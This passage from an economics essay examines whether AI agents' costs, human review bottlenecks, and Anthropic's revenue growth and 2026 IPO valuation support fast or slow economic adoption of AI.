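For example, if an agent uses $10 of computing per attempt, a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends half an hour checking each attempt, and 80% of attempts succeed, a useful result costs ($10 + $30) / 0.8 = $50. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the cost falls only to $38.75. If computing stays at $10 but review takes ten minutes instead of thirty, it falls to $25.

The Air Force's translation service had the same problem, since free computing would have cut its costs by less than a tenth. ALPAC could see the editors' wages in the Air Force's accounts, but Anthropic's customers pay their own reviewers, so that cost doesn't appear in Anthropic's revenue or margins. The fall in computing costs from 251% to 48% of revenue shows that Anthropic's business has improved, but not how much a finished piece of work costs its customers.

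Review is becoming more of a bottleneck as AI writes more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 study, followed the same developers for 28 months at a company that wanted AI to double their output. At the start most of them did not use AI, and by the end it was writing most of their code, faster than people could review it. The company could review less carefully, but then the mistakes would probably cause problems later.

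Frequent failure does not necessarily make AI a bad bargain, though. If a person who receives a bad result does the task by hand instead, trying AI first saves time whenever

$$s \times H > R$$

where H is the number of hours the task takes by hand, ignoring the cost of computing. At the 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on its employees' tasks of two to four hours, a three-hour task gives 0.46 × 3 = 1.38 hours. If a reviewer can tell in half an hour whether the result is good, the company saves almost 53 minutes per task on average, or 29%. If checking and failed repairs take an hour and a half, it loses about seven minutes.

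This may help explain why trials of similar tools have had conflicting results. Checking code is quick when running tests is enough, and slow when a developer has to make sure the code fits a large project with unwritten conventions, as in METR's first trial.

### Slow adoption and fast growth

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products and adopting them, which requires people to change how they work, and each stage moves at its own speed. A laboratory can release a better model in a few months, but a hospital has to test a product, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and retrain its staff.

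Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

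Anthropic's revenue is the most obvious evidence against them. It grew more than elevenfold in 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was about 12 times its level a year earlier. Businesses can't buy that much so quickly if they are waiting to redesign everything first. The developers in the 28-month study also changed how they worked much faster than factory owners did, though their employer required it.

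Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably answer that their theory predicts the fastest adoption in software, because developers can install a new tool the same day, test its output automatically and undo most mistakes. The queue for human review is also the sort of obstacle they describe. Revenue has grown remarkably, but it is still small compared with the economy. At their third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together would take in about $108 billion a year, less than half a percent of the American economy's output of over $30 trillion.

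Revenue can understate or overstate how much people use AI. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI, and most of them pay nothing, so revenue misses much of what they get from it. A company may also buy subscriptions that its staff rarely use. The two sides would learn more from figures on which industries are paying and whether they keep paying after the novelty wears off. Continued growth mainly in software would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the rest of the economy, while rapid growth in medicine or law would be much harder for them to explain.

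Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. That is still very fast, and one quarter is not enough to establish a trend. The company had warned in its prospectus that it expected its costs to keep rising and its losses to continue.

### What revenue can and cannot support

Sales on this scale show that customers want the product. They are weaker evidence that it saves money, because METR's developers were sure they were working faster when they were working more slowly. A business could make the same mistake for a while, but thousands of businesses are less likely to keep increasing their spending for more than a year without any of them noticing, especially when they can compare suppliers.

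Anthropic sold shares in November at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. To eventually justify that valuation at 25 times profit, which would be generous for an established business, Anthropic would have to make $60 billion a year in profit. Its total revenue is currently running at about $68 billion a year.

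Anthropic may get there, but that depends on future growth, competitors' prices and the cost of computing, none of which can be known from past sales. The price is also harder to interpret because of who some of the buyers are. Alongside the public sale, which raised $93.5 billion, Anthropic (2026) sold another $26 billion of shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA. They paid the same price as everyone else, but several of them also profit when Anthropic buys computing, so they had a reason to invest that ordinary shareholders lack.

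A fall in AI companies' share prices would not show that the technology had failed. Railways and the internet kept spreading after investors in them lost fortunes. An AI company could have a useful product and still go bankrupt because it had promised to pay for more computers than its customers needed.

Revenue is an even weaker guide to when general machine intelligence will arrive. Customers pay for help with particular jobs, so a company could earn hundreds of billions of dollars from systems that write software and answer customers' questions without building a machine that can do everything people can. It could also build such a machine before it made a profit. Revenue pays for more research and computing, which may bring the date forward, but nobody knows how much of either is needed.
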